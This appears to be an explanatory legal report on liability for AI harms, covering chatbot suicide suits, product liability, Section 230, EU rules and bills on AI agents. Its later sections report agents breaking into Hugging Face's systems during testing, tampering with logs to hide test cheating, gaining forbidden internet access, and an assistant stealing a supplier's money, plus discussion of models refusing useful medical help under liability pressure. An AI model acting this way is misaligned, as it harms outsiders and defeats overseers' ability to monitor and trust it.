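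Juries can divide fault between several parties, including the victim. Suppose the jury assigns 60% to the attacker, 20% to the developer and 20% to the hospital, which had ignored a warning to update its server. In most states the hospital's own share reduces its award from $80 million to $64 million. Under *several liability*, the developer pays only for its own 20%, or $16 million, and the hospital never collects the attacker's $48 million. Under *joint and several liability*, it can collect the whole $64 million from the developer. In the few states that keep *contributory negligence*, the hospital gets nothing because it was partly at fault. (Some states have separate rules for deliberate wrongdoers, which could change these figures.)

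An AI system cannot bear fault because it is not a legal person, but people blame it anyway. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where jurors place that blame when they can no longer assign it to the machine. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, who each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

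The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI system. About 36% blamed the system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. This participant then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

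The researchers call this "blame leakage". If the company is expected to absorb the AI's entire share of the blame, 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI showed leakage to the victim or user. But that figure includes people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Measured against proportional scaling, leakage occurred in 27% of cases, and this lower figure is better evidence that some jurors shift blame away from the company.

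In the last round, the researchers tested *liability cliffs*, percentages of fault at which a victim's compensation drops to zero or a defendant becomes liable for the whole award. They randomly assigned about two-thirds of participants to learn a rule with a cliff, while the rest learned only rules without one. An on-screen calculator showed everyone the dollar amounts that would result from their percentages.

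| Rule | Where the cliff lies | Increase in findings on the victim's side of the cliff (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 points (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing | 4.7 points (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability | A defendant with any fault may owe the whole award | 0.6 points (−6.4 to 7.5) |
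| Modified joint and several liability | A defendant with 51% or more may owe the whole award | 6.8 points (−1.3 to 14.9) |

None of the four effects was statistically significant individually, but their combined effect of 3.9 points narrowly was. Only 10 of the 258 judgements made under a cliff rule crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. The jurors who crossed it and gave reasons cited the facts of the case, and none cited the money. One juror reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim.

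Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could impose joint and several liability on those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, with little risk that jurors would invent fault to get victims paid. The wide intervals make that conclusion less certain, and participants judged alone instead of deliberating as real jurors do. The proposal would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements. The study also covered only accidents, and it treated the company running the AI as a single defendant, so it does not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

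### Whether the common law can adapt

Dickinson believes that existing law can handle most of these problems and that new statutes often do more harm than good. The main historical example is the elevator, to which nineteenth-century courts applied the ordinary duty of care. Legislatures instead wrote detailed rules that soon looked odd, such as a 1901 Minnesota law requiring licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson accepts that opaque AI systems can make fault hard to prove, but argues that judges can already use *res ipsa loquitur*, extend strict product liability, or compare an AI system's safety record with the average for people and other systems doing the same task. They can also leave the loss with the victim, who may have private insurance.

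Critics object that negligence cases focus too narrowly on single decisions. The hospital has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and a court will rarely ask whether the developer should have built such a capable model at all. Negligence law also leaves some victims uncompensated when the developer was careful. After the $30 million of testing, there is still a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss, an expected loss of $20 million, and the developer owes nothing if it occurs. Supporters of strict liability, including Gabriel Weil, would make the developer pay for that loss.

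Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful help, because they would pay for all the harm without collecting all the benefit. A model might refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine in case someone used the answer for self-harm. Weil answers that governments can subsidise beneficial AI separately, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse that particular question. Ramakrishnan's argument is strong for everyday medical advice. It is weaker for help with breaking into a hospital's network, where refusals harm the public less, though security staff sometimes need similar help.

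The elevator example supports Dickinson's argument about breach more than the one about causation. Someone injured in an elevator knows which elevator it was and can have an engineer inspect it, while the hospital may not know which model the attacker used. None of Dickinson's remedies would recover a deleted log. Insurance would pay for the hospital's repairs, but potential victims would pay the premiums, and the developer would have no added reason to make its model safer.

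### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may eventually turn for guidance to the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow its summaries of the common law. The ALI's council approved a project on AI in October 2024, according to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan lead the drafting as the project's reporters, and the participants include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

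The American Law Institute chose to write principles instead of one of its usual restatements because there were too few AI cases to restate, as The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would address a hospital's ruined scanners but not the losses of a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent.

The American Law Institute says the project's advisers and members met on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft. In early December the institute still listed the project as current, and only members and participants could see the drafts. The finished principles will not bind any court, but a judge could adopt them in a decision.

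## Product liability and the defences to it

A claimant who cannot prove that a developer was careless may still win by proving its product was defective. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay when a defective product injures someone or damages property, and bystanders can claim as well as buyers. American courts developed it in the 1960s for mass-produced goods such as cars and power tools, so a claimant against an AI company first has to persuade a judge that a model or chatbot is a product.

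### Three kinds of defect

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a missing bolt in one car. The maker is liable however careful it was. Few harms from general-purpose models fit this description, because every copy of a model is the same. A corrupted file on one server that made the model give wrong drug doses would qualify. A claimant could also argue that any answer that breaks the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour departs from the intended design, but this would turn nearly every design flaw into a manufacturing defect, because companies don't intend their products to be unsafe.

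A *design defect* is present in every copy of a product, and courts use two tests for it. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The *risk-utility* test weighs the product's dangers against its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to show a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. California, where most of the large chatbot suits are pending, accepts either test. Under its version of risk-utility, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

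The consumer expectations test suits a case where a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, because jurors need no expert to tell them that users don't expect this. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes that claim, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test would help the hacked hospital much less, because California courts reserve it for dangers that people can judge from everyday experience, and ordinary people have no settled idea of how well a model should spot a disguised request for hacking help.

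A model learns its behaviour in training, so a claimant can't point to a faulty line of code and propose a better one. But people still chose the training data, the behaviour that training rewarded, and any filters that screen conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter would stop 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly interrupt 1% of the rest:

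99,990 harmless interruptions ÷ 900 dangerous conversations stopped ≈ 111

If the filter interrupts a conversation only to display a helpline number, it does users little harm, and leaving it out looks like a defect. But if it ends the conversation, a jury could decide that too many people would lose help they needed.

It is harder to prove that different training was a feasible alternative, because training that removes one unwanted behaviour can create another. A later version of the same model that rarely shows the behaviour would be good evidence that the change was feasible. Federal courts usually bar evidence of later repairs as proof of a defect, but California courts allow it in strict liability cases.

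A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a danger they wouldn't recognise. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over a 23-year-old's suicide that alleges both a warning defect and a design defect. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably doesn't warn users about emotional dependence. Many states also expect a reasonable manufacturer to warn users about dangers it discovers after release. A warning to users wouldn't have protected the hospital, though, because the attacker intended the harm.

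Design and warning claims resemble negligence claims in practice, even though they are called "strict liability". The risk-utility test makes much the same comparison as Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Claimants benefit mainly because the evidence concerns the product, so they have less need to prove what the company's staff knew or neglected.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

American law usually defines a product as tangible property sold commercially, though the definition sometimes extends to similar things such as electricity. It normally excludes information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be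 more like a chart. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts, since it produces text and people use it as a tool.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleges that her 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this distinction illusory, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

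Goldman overstates the difficulty of separating a product's design from its content. A court can determine whether an app checked a user's age without reading any conversations. But the distinction fails for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, because sycophancy involves both training choices and the content of the model's replies. Many of the newer suits depend on sycophancy.

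Judge Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, on allegations that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Component makers are normally liable only if the component itself is defective or they took a substantial part in integrating it. Goldman feared that any company that licenses a model could now be strictly liable for other firms' products, but the allegations against Google went well beyond licensing. In the bookkeeping example, a developer that only sold access to its model would have a better defence than Google had.

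California's courts may be less receptive to product liability claims. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), the state's coordinated suits over social media addiction, a Los Angeles Superior Court judge rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

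### The suits over deaths and self-harm

*Garcia* settled in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The May 2025 ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead if the allegations were true. No appeals court reviewed that ruling because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains.

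Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could have helped, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without intervening. OpenAI denies liability. According to a summary in AllMind AI's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company argued in its response that Adam had broken the terms of use and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

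A judge joined *Raine* with eleven other cases on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The bank represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, and alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Its case raises the question of what a chatbot's maker owes to someone who never used the chatbot. The order also paused the cases, including any challenge to the claims' legal basis, until a trial judge took over.

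In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints in two days, including eight consumer protection suits by state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. In April, a judge decided that a separate federal suit over the killing in the First County Bank case can proceed alongside the state suit, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

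As of early December 2026, none of these suits had produced a reported verdict or an appellate ruling on whether ChatGPT is a defective product. Causation may be the hardest issue for a jury, since suicide usually has several causes. However, the complete chat histories give the claimants unusually good evidence of causation.

### Free speech as a defence

*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (George Mason University, 2026) quotes filings in which Character Technologies argued that *Garcia* was like earlier failed suits over songs, films and video games. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and that an award of damages restricts speech as a statute would. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech.

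That was the weakest part of the ruling. Goldman is right that words strung together are speech, and that the harder problem is identifying the speaker. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that First Amendment protection would defeat most tort claims over chatbots unless the claimant could meet the Supreme Court's incitement test, which covers only speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

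But the law has never protected all speech from liability. People can sue over defamation and fraud. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a teenager who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself, although the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide and kept only the ban on assisting it. The comparison with songs is also imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a song, can take account of what its user has just disclosed.

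Product liability claims about a chatbot's features, rather than its words, should more easily survive a First Amendment defence. Goldman argued in 2025 that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring them. A month after the *Garcia* ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. General-purpose chatbots differ from those websites, but the First Amendment no longer categorically bars the government from requiring age checks.

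### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". This is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. A company that helps create or develop the information, even in part, isn't protected for that information.

An AI company can argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote, in response to a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. OpenAI raised Section 230 in its *Raine* response. Families suing over a shooting at Florida State University reply that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with users instead of passively storing other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. (OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss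 one such suit, mainly because it could not have known the gunman's plans, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.)

The families have the better reading of Section 230 when the model writes a sentence that appears in none of its sources, but the company's argument is stronger when the model quotes a web page word for word. Even Sam Altman appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230 in 2023, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that year that it might not cover generated text, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

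No appeals court has settled how Section 230 applies to chatbots, and trial courts have mostly avoided the question. The *Garcia* ruling did not address it, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that courts in early generative AI cases had assessed claims about a system's design without discussing it. The clearest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which a judge accepted that adverts written by Meta's AI tools for scammers could plausibly be Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call this unprecedented. The immunity remains strong where the harmful material comes from other people. Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* that a judge in July 2026 was inclined to dismiss claims about the design of Google's school laptops and software on that ground.

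Defamation suits test the same defences without the dispute over what counts as a product. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused in July to dismiss an activist's claim that Google's AI had invented damaging allegations about him. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she left the novel issues for later, including his claim that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. He says he learned this from the chatbot. OpenAI won an earlier case in Georgia in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The judge ruled that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings could not reasonably have taken its false statement as fact.

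The two defences are awkward to combine because Section 230 requires a company to attribute the words to someone else, while the most natural free-speech argument treats them as the company's own. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against TikTok, reasoning that Section 230 did not protect the company's recommendations if they were its own expression. A company can avoid naming the speaker by relying on users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did. Section 230 may fit a deployer better than a developer, because a firm that displays answers from another company's model can at least say that someone else provided them.

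### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU has answered through legislation many of the product liability questions that American courts are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product whether customers download it or use it online. The recitals include AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. A model released before that date stays under the 1985 rules, but a later update that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new ones.

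Suppose a patient asks a health app built on a general-purpose model how much of a medicine to take, follows the answer and suffers liver damage. The patient must prove that the app was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

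If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of questions about doses. It must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
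- or an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically produces. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. The presumptions would matter a great deal for learned models, because a claimant would not have to explain why the model gave the answer it did.

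The patient could sue the app's maker, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. Neither can exclude liability through its terms of service. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist at release, unless it arose from a software update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at release and for as long as it controlled the product. A developer could not use this second defence for a danger that ordinary testing would have revealed.

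The app's maker might still argue that a wrong dose is information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A court could distinguish the app, since the directive expressly covers software and the app generated the advice for this patient. The American dispute over whether ideas are products could therefore still arise in Europe.

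Only natural persons can claim, which excludes both the hacked hospital and the supplier in the bookkeeping example.

| Loss | EU directive | Typical American product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Covered | Covered |
| Psychological harm | Covered if medically recognised | Varies by state, often limited without physical injury |
| Private property, other than the product itself | Covered | Covered |
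| Property used only for business | Excluded | Covered |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Covered unless used professionally | Unsettled |
| Purely financial loss | Excluded | Usually excluded |

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model would not be liable for its defects, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells would be. A large developer that releases open weights to attract paying customers would struggle to show that the release was not commercial.

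Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved an implementing bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for losses that its delay caused.

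### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including those against businesses that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

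In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between the member states and Parliament, and it formally withdrew it that October. Axel Voss, the German MEP who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary.

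Critics are right that the product rules do not fill the gap. The rules exclude discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss, and they generally do not make a business liable for merely using a defective system. Claims outside the rules depend on 27 national laws, which differ widely. French courts, for example, compensate financial loss much more readily than German ones. But the withdrawn directive would have helped less than its name suggests, because it left each country's definition of fault in place. It would probably not have given a right to disclosure to the supplier whose money the bookkeeping assistant took, because that right covered only high-risk systems and such an assistant is not normally one.

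### Bills in Congress

Two American bills would settle parts of the dispute in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and missing warnings. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue, and states could keep stronger protections.

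This would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A jury would still have to decide which alternative design was reasonable, and a company could still raise a First Amendment defence.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (S. 2081), introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its design specifications, explain its known limits to the professionals, and keep this material up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. A patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice.

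This division makes sense if the doctor can check the model's answer, but less sense if the model is more accurate than the doctor and gives no usable explanation. The patient would also lose a defendant with far more money than most doctors have. The bill would not affect *Raine* or the other chatbot suits, because the users in those cases dealt with the chatbot directly rather than through a professional. Congress has passed neither bill.

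## Harm by AI agents that nobody ordered

Many legal wrongs, including nearly all serious crimes, require proof that a person intended the forbidden act or knew about it. An AI agent can commit such an act without anyone intending it or knowing about it. In the bookkeeping example, an employee told the assistant to improve the month's cash flow, and it broke into a supplier's account. If the employee had broken in personally, a prosecutor could have charged hacking and theft. But the employee only wanted better cash flow, and the developer may never have heard of the supplier. Nobody can prosecute the assistant either, because it is not a legal person.

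The July intrusions raised the same problem on a larger scale. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in compromising Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that agents had also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their test, partly by interfering with logs. Prosecutors normally treat a cover-up as evidence of a guilty mind, but the agents' cover-up is not evidence of what any person at OpenAI intended.

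### Computer-crime law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Accidental damage can also be a crime under the act, but only if the person got in intentionally. The act therefore applies to a user who tells an agent to hack a rival, because the agent is then just a tool. It also applies to a user who knowingly approves an agent's plan to use a stolen password.

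The employee, the wholesaler, the software firm and the developer in the bookkeeping example all escape criminal liability. A company can be guilty through an employee who acted on its behalf, but only if that employee had the required intent. Victims can sue under the same act, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they too must prove that the access was intentional.

A company can also learn of an intrusion while it is happening. If an engineer sees that an agent has entered a stranger's server and lets it continue, the company will struggle to argue that the access was unintentional. This gives an advantage to companies that don't monitor their agents, because they are less likely to learn of an intrusion while it is happening. Courts limit the advantage by treating people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but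 failing to install monitors is normally just carelessness, which doesn't meet that test.

### Rules for employees and animals

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, the wholesaler would have to compensate the supplier, because the assistant was doing a job the wholesaler had given it. The employee who typed the instruction would not be liable under this rule, since employees aren't liable for their employer's other workers. The developer would not be liable either, unless it was running the agent itself, as OpenAI was in July.

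Vicarious liability transfers an employee's wrong to the employer, but in law an AI agent commits no wrong to transfer. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could still hold the wholesaler responsible for its instrument, but only under another rule, such as negligence.

*Negligent supervision* avoids this difficulty because it concerns the supervisor's own conduct. The supplier would have to show that the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the assistant might do something like this, and failed to act. If the assistant had tried another firm's password in March and the wholesaler left it connected, the wholesaler would probably be liable for a theft in April. A careful wholesaler would not be liable, and a careless one might not be either if its agent had shown no earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI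 is at greater risk of liability because one of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in May.

Under the law on dangerous animals, a keeper can be liable without being careless. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) mentions this law as one way to trace harm by a non-person back to a person. If a tiger escapes and mauls somebody, its keeper is liable however strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is unusually dangerous, although many states have since made owners liable for a first bite.

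A research model with its safeguards removed resembles the tiger, and a commercial bookkeeping assistant resembles the dog. On that analogy, OpenAI would be liable for what happened in July without proof of carelessness. The wholesaler would be liable only if it already knew of the assistant's tendency, and the developer that sold the model would not be liable, just as a breeder usually isn't. But courts developed these rules mainly for physical injuries and might refuse to extend them to copied data or stolen money.

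### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to argue that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" a claimant alleges. The law, AB 316, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a claim, so a supplier suing for negligence would still have to prove duty, breach and causation. The developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The argument that nobody could have foreseen what the assistant would do comes close to the forbidden defence, and judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The law applies only to civil cases, so it does not help a prosecutor prove intent.

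### Lawsuits over the July intrusions

A suit over the Hugging Face hack may be the first test of AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Liu reports that LASST is not asking for damages but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

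LASST argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI "and it is thus responsible". AB 316 alone doesn't establish that, because LASST must also prove that OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and OpenAI can deny this without blaming the agents' autonomy. LASST's better argument is its factual allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But OpenAI could have known that its agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

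LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer-crime law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, and LASST is neither.

California's suit does not require proof that OpenAI intended a hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Both claims concern decisions that people at OpenAI made. In an earlier nuisance case over lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard, but not that they meant to poison anyone.

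OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It has also warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state says that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. These details come from Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, who also reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. How the court counts violations will matter greatly:

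80 incidents × $2,500 = $200,000

1 million misled users × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem at "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents give that reply some support, but other companies' failures are not normally a defence.

Hugging Face would be a more natural claimant than LASST because the agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. He had not sued, and OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A court would be unlikely to order either remedy in that form. Damages would cover losses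 that Hugging Face could prove, such as the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems.

### The Senate's push for new liability

Senator Josh Hawley, who held the 30 September 2026 hearing at which Painter testified, used it to argue for a liability bill. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Roll Call described the bill as planned, but later the same day *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

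Hawley summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but his bill requires recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would mainly give victims a new federal claim in cases they could often already win under state law. Its criminal provisions, as reported, also leave the central problem unsolved. Someone who deploys an agent to commit a crime already has the necessary intent, but the employee in the bookkeeping example had no such intent and deployed the agent to improve cash flow.

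Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI agents, because legislators wrote those laws for human offenders. He recommended strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. His proposal would go further than Hawley's bill for the worst accidents, but it would cover the Hugging Face hack only if a model-sharing platform counted as critical infrastructure.

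### Judging what the agent did

One way to avoid the problem of intent is to judge AI systems by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way. The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed this in 2024, describing AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They proposed holding the people and companies behind the systems responsible, and argued that a business should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program. Under this approach, the supplier would not have to prove what anyone intended, because breaking into its account falls short of the standard expected of a reasonable bookkeeper.

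The proposal works well for compensation but does not settle which of several companies should pay. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) addresses that question by classifying how the person and the agent were working together when the harm occurred. In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the goal or gives advice and the other carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues an aim that no person gave it.

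A court would classify a harmful step by examining the interaction log to determine whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. Yao applies this scheme to four cases from lawsuits and press reports.

| Case | What the AI did | Category | Who would be liable |
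|---|---|---|---|
| A man wanted a speaking slot or meetings at Davos | Agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs | Collaboration, with the agent choosing the means | The developer, tool provider or deployer if nothing limited such commitments; the user's share rises if he gave it blanket authority |
| Lawyers used ChatGPT for a court brief | Invented judicial decisions, which the lawyers cited | Collaboration, with people following the AI | The developer if the interface hid its uncertainty; otherwise mainly the lawyers |
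| A companion chatbot, based on *Garcia* | Drifted into encouraging self-harm | Autonomous drift | The developer, under strict product liability |
| A coding agent whose contribution a software maintainer rejected | Published a personal attack on the maintainer | Collaboration that turned into drift | The operator or the developer, depending on the freedom each gave it |

The bookkeeping assistant would fall under collaborative planning, because taking the supplier's money was a means to the employee's goal. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor. A client who asks for a result without directing how to achieve it usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Liability would therefore shift from the employee to whoever built or deployed the assistant without requiring approval for risky steps.

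The comparison fails on who pays, because a human contractor who commits a wrong is personally liable, whereas an AI agent has no money to pay damages. Yao's treatment of drift has the same weakness. It relies on the rule that an employer isn't liable for an employee who abandons work for private ends (a "frolic"). Under that rule the employee pays, but Yao makes the developer pay. The old rules don't require this, though it may be good policy, since the developer can often add safeguards most cheaply.

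The more useful part is a proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require an agent to ask for confirmation before any high-risk act, show how certain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If the logs were missing, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled them. Coding tools such as Claude Code already ask permission before certain technical steps, but Yao wants agents to ask before legally important ones too, such as large payments. It is far easier for a judge to check whether a confirmation step existed than whether a model's training was adequate. But a person who sees fifty requests a day may approve them all without reading them.

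### Crimes without intent

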